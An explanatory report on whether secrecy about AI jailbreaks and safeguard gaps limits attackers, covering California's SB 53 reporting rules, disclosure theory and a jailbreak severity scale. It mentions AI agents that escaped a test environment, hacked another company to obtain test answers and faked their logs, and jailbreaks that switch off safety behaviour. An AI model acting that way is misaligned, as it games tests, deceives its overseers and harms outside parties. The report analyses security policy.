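# Does keeping AI jailbreaks and safeguard gaps secret reduce what attackers can do?

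## What is kept secret, and from whom

AI companies build safeguards into their public models, which are measures to stop the models from giving dangerous help, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Safeguards sometimes fail, and developers, the outside experts who test their models, and some governments know of failures they have not published. If a developer reports a way past its safeguards to a government agency, and the agency keeps the report confidential, does the secrecy make any difference to attackers?

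Critics think secrecy makes little difference to what attackers can do. They call it security through obscurity, because attackers find the same weakness on their own or share it with each other, while secrecy mostly leaves researchers, customers and other developers uninformed. Defenders of confidentiality reply that repairs take time, and that early publication gives the details to people who would never have worked them out. Who is right depends a good deal on what a vulnerability report contains and who else already knows it.

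### How developers protect a model

Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that users reach them only through the developer's servers, so the developer can update their safeguards at any time. The developer first trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can then add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It can also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal, and reserve some abilities for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. These safeguards overlap on purpose, so a classifier may block a request that the model would have answered, and a user who gets past both may still lose their account later.

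A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for only one question, and only some of the time. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology, so an attacker can use it to pursue a long project instead of getting a single answer. The value of either kind depends on its capability gain, which is what it lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. If a textbook or a freely downloadable model gives the same help, there is no gain, and keeping the jailbreak secret does not reduce what attackers can do.

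A safeguard gap is a known weakness in a safeguard, whether or not anyone has used it. The developer of a hosted model can close a gap for every user at once. The patch window is the time between discovering a weakness and fixing it.

Weight security is the protection of a model's unreleased weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model without the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account checks, which stay on the developer's servers. A jailbreak gives an attacker answers only until the developer repairs the gap, but a thief keeps the model permanently, and a later repair protects only the models that were not stolen. US law already keeps comparable details about nuclear plants, known as safeguards information, out of public view. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, nobody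 can update or recall the copies.

### Four kinds of secret

At least four things about a safeguard can be kept secret, and people who argue about secrecy do not always mean the same one.

Secrecy can cover four kinds of information. The first is the safeguard's design: which examples the classifier was trained on, what the monitoring is meant to detect, and where the thresholds are set. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The second is the existence of a gap. If a developer announces that testers got past its biology safeguards last month and that it has since fixed the problem, attackers learn that a gap existed and perhaps that a similar one remains, but not how to find it. The third is the technique, meaning the steps that exploit the gap. The fourth is evidence of harm: whether anyone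 used the gap, for what, and with what result.

The dispute is mainly about whether to keep the technique secret. An attacker who learns only that a gap exists still has to search for it, though with more reason to expect success. An attacker who has the technique can skip the search and may not need any skill at jailbreaking. Evidence of harm is less useful to attackers, but very useful to anyone judging how serious the problem is. Developers who withhold it are more likely to be worried about their reputation, lawsuits or users' privacy than about copycats.

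Disclosing one kind of information about a gap can reveal another. A careful account of a misuse case can reveal the technique, and naming the classifier that failed narrows an attacker's search. But in principle a developer can publish a good deal about a gap and still withhold the part an attacker most wants.

### Who may know

Knowledge of a gap usually starts with one finder, who may be an employee, a paid tester, an academic, a hobbyist or an attacker. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. An embargo is an agreed period of silence while the developer repairs the weakness. Some finders never publish because they have signed non-disclosure agreements. Someone not bound by any agreement may also find the same weakness independently. This is called rediscovery, and it can end the secret even if nobody leaks it.

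Developers can share what they know about jailbreaks and safeguard gaps with competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the firms that have signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers exploitable flaws in AI safety or security, threats of unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how exactly firms use the agreement. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell whether one company or several know a technique that the public does not.

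A developer can also share what it knows about a gap outside the industry, with regulators or, more widely, with the public. Each wider audience adds people who can check a repair or protect themselves, but also people who can leak. These audiences don't all need the same information. A regulator can act on knowing that a gap exists and how bad it was, while another developer that wants to check its own model for the same weakness can do little without the technique itself.

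### What California requires developers to report

California has written rules for what a developer must tell the government and what the government may then tell everyone else. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

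- Someone accesses, modifies or steals the weights of a frontier model without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The threshold for "catastrophic" is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
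- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A jailbreak that harmed nobody does not seem to fit any of these four categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of them require actual harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak a user gets around the developer's safeguards. A jailbroken AI agent that hides its work from the developer's monitoring on an attacker's orders could be a borderline case, but the episode would still have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A universal jailbreak that a tester finds,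 demonstrates and hands over falls outside the duty to report. More surprisingly, a theft of model weights by outsiders also falls outside it, as long as nobody has yet died or been injured as a result.

Legislators added the harm requirement late, to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the month the bill became law, lists a change that limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. An earlier New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, was broader. It counted the theft of weights, the unauthorized use of a model and the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as safety incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A serious universal jailbreak would plausibly have qualified. The laws that New York and Illinois later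 adopted define the term exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides incidents into harm events and near misses, which could have done harm but did not. These laws mostly require reports of harm events, and an unexploited jailbreak is at most a near miss.

An incident that did not involve a jailbreak has tested the reporting threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers for the exercise. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The evaluation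 nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception. A spokesperson for the office nonetheless told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." Since a real intrusion into another company's servers did not meet the threshold, a jailbreak that a tester demonstrates in private is unlikely to meet it.

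Reports also don't have to include much detail. The state requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. A developer can provide all of that without describing the technique. An attacker who obtained a minimal report would learn that something went wrong and roughly what resulted, but not the steps. The finder and the developer know those, so their secrecy probably matters more to attackers than the state's.

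### What California keeps confidential

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets anyone request state documents. The closing section of SB 53, whose full text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the reason that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident." The concern about compromising a response applies only until the response is over, but the exemption has no expiry date.

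The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Even these recipients may get redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor. It must contain anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed and leave out anything that would compromise the same interests. The first report may be short because few events meet the definition.

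Members of the public can report incidents too, and Cal OES promises both them and developers a confidential channel on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which leads to the state's reporting portal. However, the exemption from the Public Records Act covers reports "of a critical safety incident," and a harmless jailbreak is not one. A developer that volunteered a detailed account of such a jailbreak might have to rely on some other exemption to keep it from the public. If so, the statute most clearly protects the reports it requires, and a cautious company lawyer has a reason to advise against sending any others.

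SB 53 requires more openness about the design of safeguards. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that covers several topics, including how they mitigate catastrophic risks and secure unreleased model weights. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those same concerns permit, describe the character of each redaction and justify it. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer may be within the law if it says nothing about a jailbreak, but would not be if it falsely assured the public that no serious gap exists.

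New York and the European Union keep incident reports confidential too. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and exempts the reports from the state's public records law. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information they obtain.

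These rules may soon apply to more information. The Governor of California's November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out recommendations that include wider incident reporting, though they are not yet law. Arnold and Llerena want model theft and loss of control to be reported even when no harm has followed, along with other events that reveal failures of safety or security. If California moves in that direction and also asks for more detail, its Office of Emergency Services will start to hold descriptions of gaps that nobody has exploited and developers may not have closed.

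## The case that secrecy does little to stop attackers

People distrusted secrecy as a way to protect systems long before there were computers. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six principles for secure military encryption in *La Cryptographie Militaire*. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is, roughly translated, that a system must not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if the enemy steals it (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*). The mathematician Claude Shannon later wrote that designers should assume "the enemy knows the system being used."

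Both of them still expected an army to keep its key secret. The key is a piece of information that the sender and recipient share, and an enemy who knows the method still needs it to read a message. A key of 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible values, and each extra digit doubles that number, so a designer can calculate how long it would take to try them all, but nobody can calculate how long a design will stay secret. A leaked key is also easy to replace, while a leaked design may mean building a new system. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore to keep the secret in something small that the owner can change.

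The US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies the same idea when it chooses encryption standards. It makes competitors publish their designs in full and invites everyone to look for weaknesses before anyone relies on the designs.

### From cryptography to AI

Hall and colleagues, computer scientists at New York University, call the tradition that grew out of Kerckhoffs's work "security by transparency" and ask what people in AI could learn from it. They concede more to secrecy than critics of obscurity often do. They accept that attackers may well have a harder time if a developer builds the best protection it can and then keeps quiet about how it works, because attackers first have to figure out the system. But they object to secrecy as the main protection. They think it gives the owner a false sense of security, and that decades of experience show closed systems tend to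 end up less robust.

They also distinguish a vulnerability, which is the flaw in the system, from an attack, which is one way of exploiting it. A developer that hides a jailbreak still has the flaw, and someone else may find it by another route.

It is less clear how far this argument applies to safeguards. Hall and colleagues are writing about openness in AI generally, including openness about training data, and they don't argue that anyone should publish working jailbreaks. They also acknowledge that the comparison with computer security is imperfect. People game a metric once they know that decisions depend on it, so revealing everything about how an AI system works can make it less useful, and they know of no good parallel to this in security research. A safety classifier's threshold seems to be such a metric, since an attacker who knows which score triggers a block can try to stay below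 it. They also cite AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison than cybersecurity, because flaws in AI, like those in biology, are hard to fix. Biosecurity researchers are much warier than cybersecurity researchers of publishing dangerous findings.

### Publication as pressure

In the late 1980s and 1990s, people who found software flaws shared them through online magazines and email lists such as Bugtraq. Some practiced full disclosure, which means immediately telling the public everything about an attack. The main argument for it is that it gives companies an incentive to fix flaws. A company can put off repairing a secret flaw because its customers don't know to complain and will bear much of the eventual harm. Once the flaw is public, delay becomes embarrassing and expensive. Publication also warns other designers against making the same mistake.

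The history of data anonymization, as Hall and colleagues tell it, fits this argument. Organizations used to publish sensitive records after removing names and other identifying details, assuming that nobody could then tell whose records they were. Specialists doubted this quite early, but general warnings did not persuade organizations to take the risk seriously. They did so only after researchers had identified people in published data, including data from AOL and Netflix. Organizations then changed their practice and now seem less willing to release records that would do damage if someone identified the people in them, though they could not recall the data they had already published.

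That story is about showing that an attack works, which doesn't always require giving everyone the means to repeat it. Most security researchers have stopped short of full disclosure. According to Hall and colleagues, the field generally prefers a graded process that starts with telling the developer, and holds that some form of public disclosure should eventually follow. So the people most hostile to security through obscurity mostly accept keeping a technique secret for a while. They object to keeping it secret permanently, and to companies that treat the person who reports a flaw as the problem. Hall and colleagues see the same hostility toward people who report flaws in AI, where the terms of service of many prominent tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find them, and where some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. The incentive argument alone can't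 settle whether disclosure speeds up repair, which is an empirical question.

### The argument applied to jailbreaks

Withholding a jailbreak protects people only from an attacker who would use it, doesn't have it, wouldn't soon find it and has no equally good substitute. Critics of secrecy think few serious attackers fit that description. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers already share and sell working jailbreaks.
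2. Those who don't have one can find one, because safeguards have many weaknesses and repairs rarely remove the underlying cause.
3. Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so silence about a gap in one doesn't buy time for a fix.
4. Secrecy therefore mainly keeps users, rival developers and lawmakers ignorant.

There is good evidence that some attackers already have working jailbreaks. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial tool on jailbroken versions of Anthropic's Claude models. The tool does penetration testing, which means trying to break into computer systems. Companies also pay for this to test their own defenses. Even if Anthropic kept the gap secret, Trim would still have the jailbreak, and customers could use the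 tool without knowing how the jailbreak works. Since Trim can charge for the tool, probably not every attacker has a working jailbreak, although customers may be paying mainly for the tool's other features. Secrecy might still stop people who can neither find a jailbreak nor buy one.

Keeping one jailbreak secret also does little if attackers can find others, which seems likely. When a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made headlines in June 2026, 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for AI vulnerabilities, already had 11 others, according to its article *One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11*. 0DIN calls 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before the testing was finished.

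But 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. It counts the drop from 130 to 11, more than 90%, as real progress, though the short testing period may explain part of it. This is a problem for the critics, because keeping any one jailbreak secret matters more when there are fewer of them. 0DIN offers a tool that scans for jailbreaks, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the ones that remain.

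Researchers as well as hackers claim that repairs rarely remove the cause. A post on ICLR Blogposts, a site for essays connected with a machine-learning conference, criticizes most new jailbreak papers for reworking well-known weaknesses. The post argues that getting past a patch with a slightly different attack is no great discovery, because patches don't fix the underlying vulnerability. This supports the idea that attackers will find whatever jailbreaks remain. But it also weakens the case for publishing, because if another variation on a known jailbreak teaches researchers almost nothing, defenders lose little when its finder keeps it private. The jailbreaks most worth publishing reveal a new kind of weakness, and those would presumably also help attackers most.

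The post also concedes that models have become more robust in practice, and credits most of this to closed, complicated systems with many components. In other words, attackers have a harder time when they can't see the system they are attacking. The author isn't reassured, because every system has been broken in some way and closed systems also make it harder for researchers to measure whether anyone is solving the real problem.

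The critics are plainly right about open-weight models, but that doesn't tell us much about hosted ones.

### Who stays uninformed

Secrecy can keep information even from the developer. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government issued an order that led the company to disable it and Mythos 5, a more restricted model. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak. It had seen a demonstration, but said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. The demonstration revealed a few minor, known software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak.

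If that account is right, the gap gave attackers almost no new capability, and the secrecy mostly hampered the one company that could have fixed it. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known things it didn't share.

Secrecy also keeps information from customers and lawmakers. A hospital choosing between two models can't compare how often their safeguards fail if neither developer publishes its failures. Lawmakers don't learn much more, since even California's reporting law seems to leave out jailbreaks that haven't hurt anyone. These are real drawbacks, but they don't show that secrecy fails to slow attackers down, and critics sometimes confuse the two claims.

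### Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply to a known flaw?

Kerckhoffs was giving advice about design. A developer who follows it builds a classifier that should hold up even if attackers know how it works. His advice doesn't cover what to do when someone discovers that the classifier doesn't hold up. By then the classifier has failed his test, and publishing the flaw won't fix it. Someone could agree with everything Kerckhoffs wrote and still want the finder to stay quiet until the developer has repaired the gap.

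Critics can reply that a safeguard which fails as soon as people know its weakness was relying on that weakness staying secret. By the standards cryptographers apply to keys, this is a poor secret, because nobody chose it, nobody can calculate how many attempts an attacker will need to find it, and the developer can't simply replace it. Retraining the model or adding another classifier may leave different weaknesses. On this view, during an embargo the developer is running the kind of system that Kerckhoffs warned against.

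This seems correct as a description of the safeguard, but it is less convincing as an argument for publishing. It most directly implies that, until the gap is repaired, the developer shouldn't trust the safeguard and should watch accounts more closely, restrict the dangerous ability or withdraw the model. It doesn't follow that fewer people would be harmed if the technique were public in the meantime.

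The case against secrecy depends largely on what other protections are in place. If a jailbreak gets past the model's refusals but a classifier still blocks most of the answers, and the developer bans accounts that keep trying, secrecy is one protection among several, which Hall and colleagues can accept. Critics have their strongest case when a universal jailbreak gets past every layer and secrecy is almost the only protection left, because the developer may be telling customers that its model is safe while only hoping that nobody else finds the gap. Even then, critics have to explain why the public needs the technique itself and not just the news that the safeguards failed.

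### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker who made his name with universal jailbreaks, is a well-known opponent of secrecy. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview from December 2025, introduces him as a leader of BT6, a group of 28 hackers who favor "radical transparency" and open-source AI security. However, on July 24, 2026, Pliny said that he had a jailbreak that worked on all major models and that he would not release it. He also doubted that releasing it would make the world more dangerous.

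If he meant that, protecting the public can't have been his main reason for holding back. He may have stayed quiet because of what happened in June. Pliny had claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and 0DIN describes his post as the immediate cause of the government's order. Other reports trace the order to a jailbreak that Amazon found. Either way, finders had just learned that a jailbreak could lead to everyone losing access to a model, and someone who likes using these models might stay quiet for that reason alone. So Pliny's silence doesn't show that he thinks secrecy works. His doubt about the danger isn't strong evidence that secrecy does little, either, because nobody can check whether he's right without the technique.

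The July claim remains unconfirmed and calls for some caution, since Anthropic disputed the June one. Anthropic said that Pliny's examples did not prove a real jailbreak of Fable 5's core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. As long as the technique stays private, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has closed the gap in a routine update without knowing that Pliny had found it, or whether another hacker has found the same technique and is using it now.

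It also matters whether Pliny told the developers. When a jailbreak works on every major model, each company has to fix its own, and a company that doesn't know about the gap can close it only by luck. If Pliny told them privately, keeping the jailbreak from the public gives them time to fix it, but if he told nobody, the gap may stay open until someone less scrupulous finds it.

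## The case that withholding specifics buys time

Even if secrecy doesn't stop every attacker, the case for keeping jailbreaks confidential holds if some attackers could use a jailbreak but couldn't find one, and if the developer can fix the gap before those attackers get hold of it. Whether this is realistic depends on the kind of knowledge involved, so a rule that suits software flaws may not suit jailbreaks.

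### Who gains when researchers publish

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Drawing on arguments from computer security, critics argued that attackers would build such models anyway and that researchers needed access to work on defenses. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

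Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that these arguments fit AI. A publication can help both attackers and defenders, and they wanted a way to judge which it helps more.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge even if it weren't published, which they call counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover it themselves or learn it from each other. Researchers often say that if they don't publish, someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as a reason to publish, because every research group could give it. They think each group should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

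Whether attackers can use what they read depends on what else they need. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Attackers can also exploit defensive knowledge, for instance by studying how a detection system works to evade it.

Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone." It is wider if only a handful of experts could have made the discovery, or if the publication includes a finished tool that beginners can use.

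A working universal jailbreak may take an expert a long time to find but little skill to use, so there could be many attackers who could use it but not find it themselves. This is the best argument for publishing the fact that a gap exists while withholding the technique. The protection may not last, though. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a publication without practical tools often leads to further work that makes the knowledge easier to apply.

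How much disclosure helps defenders depends first on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway. A warning helps little if everyone already knows about the danger, and more if there are many hidden weaknesses and this one is news. The benefit also depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. A company can change the code of its own website in one place, but replacing physical hardware all over the world may take years.

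### Why software may be a poor guide

Most of these points favor publishing software flaws. A developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find flaws on their own, because software has a constant supply of them. Shevlane and Dafoe think this makes a reasonable case for publishing, at least after the developer has had time to prepare a patch.

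They contrast this with a flaw in locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key to every door. There was no cheap repair, so owners would have had to replace their lock systems building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a design for enriching uranium helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

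Shevlane and Dafoe compare much of AI to locks, whose flaws are hard to fix, because people often misuse AI to exploit ordinary social habits that nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, a habit society would lose a lot by giving up. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it would require someone to monitor private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than with computer security research. They don't consider the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

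They were writing about AI research that people could misuse, though, while a jailbreak is a flaw in a particular product, which the developer of a hosted model can repair centrally. Their main reason for caution, that nobody can patch society, therefore applies less directly to jailbreaks. The harm an attacker does with a jailbroken model may still be hard to defend against, but the developer can stop the model from helping.

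It is less clear that jailbreaks can be repaired as well as software can. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is fundamental to a system or whether a fairly superficial change would remove it. The post on ICLR Blogposts claims that patches for jailbreaks rarely remove the underlying cause. If so, a repair that a developer can deliver to everyone immediately may still be incomplete. Secrecy would then buy time for a fix that stops the known technique but perhaps not close variants of it.

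### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor, had asked a similar question more than a decade earlier. Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a famous slogan of the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that each is right in its own setting. It depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

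| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

The value of secrecy depends on the jailbreak. An old jailbreak that attackers and developers both know is in the public domain, so keeping quiet about it achieves nothing. A new one that affects a single hosted model is more like a military secret once the developer has the details, since the public can't help much with the repair. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models falls under information sharing, because the other companies need the technique as much as attackers want it.

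Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many independent users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to put a defense in place for all of them. Ordinary software often meets these conditions. Its makers can write a patch, but they have to tell the public about it so that people will install it, and attackers read the same announcement. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so the company can repair it without publishing the details. The public may still have good reasons to want those details, such as putting pressure on a slow company.

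But Swire's argument also partly supports critics of secrecy. Hidden defenses work best against a first attack. If attackers can easily try again and again, they learn how the defenses work, which is why secrecy protects firewalls, encryption and mass-market software less. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post on Swire's paper, frames this in terms of how easily attackers can probe a system.

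The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to part of Swire's argument because attackers can run a program as many times as they need. Swire replied that this isn't always possible when the program is running on someone else's system (Aitel, 2004, *Security & Obscurity*). Hosted models fall between these cases because anyone with an account can try thousands of prompts, but the developer can watch the attempts and close the account. Keeping a jailbreak secret therefore helps a developer more if the developer also makes it hard to search for jailbreaks.

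### A severity score that counts secrecy

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, which became obvious in June when a jailbreak led to the suspension of Fable 5. CJS is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

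Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for help that matches or greatly speeds up an expert and would have severe consequences.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
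- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total determines a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can't lower the level but can raise it, for instance if no repair is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another open gap.

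One of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks, is rated CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). At the other end of the scale, a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Another example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of logging software. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that could find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and rates the jailbreak as severe. A jailbreak that let a model find the same flaw today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and attackers would gain nothing from the model's help. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall once the flaws it helps find are public, though it can also rise if the jailbreak itself is published.

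Secrecy affects the discoverability score. A technique gets full marks if it is public, or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" if it is "kept confidential by a trusted reporter," so as worded, confidentiality alone is enough.

That seems too generous. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak in an afternoon and reports it only to Anthropic. An attacker may have found it just as quickly the week before. The risk depends on whether attackers have the technique or soon will, and the tester's silence is weak evidence about that. How long the search took is better evidence. The draft doesn't settle how to treat a jailbreak that the tester kept secret but found in an afternoon, which might make it easy enough to find to count as effectively public.

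Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) quotes a shorter description of the axes that Anthropic had published a few days earlier. In that version, a technique scored low on discoverability if it required specialist knowledge and high if it was widely known and available online. This description didn't mention confidential reporting.

The change has some merit, because a jailbreak posted online is immediately available to everyone and one that a tester reports privately is not. A scale that ignored this difference would miss part of the risk. But the private report should probably earn only partial credit. A more cautious rule would give a 0 only if the technique had been hard to find and the developer had searched its records for earlier uses and found none. The current scale can't be used as evidence that secrecy works, because that is one of its assumptions.

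Resilient Cyber objects more broadly that severity scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Organizations spent years deciding what to patch mainly by CVSS scores, and the article cites research finding that this was no better than choosing at random. It also warns that people will distrust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. The warning is reasonable, though the article's author helped found a competing scoring project. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November. The forum is an industry body, so its involvement may not reassure the doubters.

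### What attackers do with published flaws

The argument for withholding specifics depends on the assumption that attackers use what others publish. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) tested this for software in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, comparing flaws that the finder announced to everyone at once with flaws that the finder first reported privately. According to their summary for LSE Business Review, they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a course summary by Siddharth Bhattacharya.

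After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and the risk of a first attack was higher. The effect was larger when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. But the total number of attacks was about the same. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner, which Mitra and Ransbotham take as a sign that publication made defenders act faster too. They don't conclude that private reporting is better. Finders chose how to disclose each flaw, so the two groups of flaws may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully account for.

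Withholding the details did delay attacks, as defenders of confidentiality claim, but it doesn't seem to have prevented many. However, attacks on software can continue long after a patch exists because some firms don't install it, and hosted models don't have that problem. If a hosted model gets a good fix before attackers learn the technique, attacks that would only have been delayed with software may never happen.

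Attackers who exploit a flaw now seem to do so quickly. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured the time between a flaw's public record and its appearance in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The median for each year from 2022 to 2026 was between 2 and 5 days. In each of those years, 24 to 30% of the flaws were in the catalogue on or before the day of the public record.

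These figures cover only flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of their record, so they describe the fast cases. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, uses the company's own list without that limit and reports a median of 80 days. Of the 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 23% had been exploited by the day their records appeared. Another 15% were exploited within a month, and about 30% took more than a year. Both sets of figures can make attackers look slower than they were, because an attacker may have used a flaw for some time before anybody noticed.

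A confidential report does not prove that attackers are unaware of a flaw. Attackers were already using roughly a quarter of the flaws listed as exploited by the time the public heard of them. But most flaws never appear on such lists. VulnCheck counted one newly exploited flaw for roughly every 70 published in the half-year, and combining its figures suggests that attackers were known to be using only about one in 300 flaws by the day of publication. It is therefore usually safe to assume that nobody has yet exploited an average software flaw. That assumption is less safe for the flaws attackers most want, which would presumably include a universal jailbreak.

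AI has made flaws much easier to find. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 public records of flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Yet they see no noticeable drop in the time from publication to attack, even though Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has built attacks on web browsers from public patches within hours. They can't tell whether defenders are keeping up or attackers aren't yet using AI at scale.

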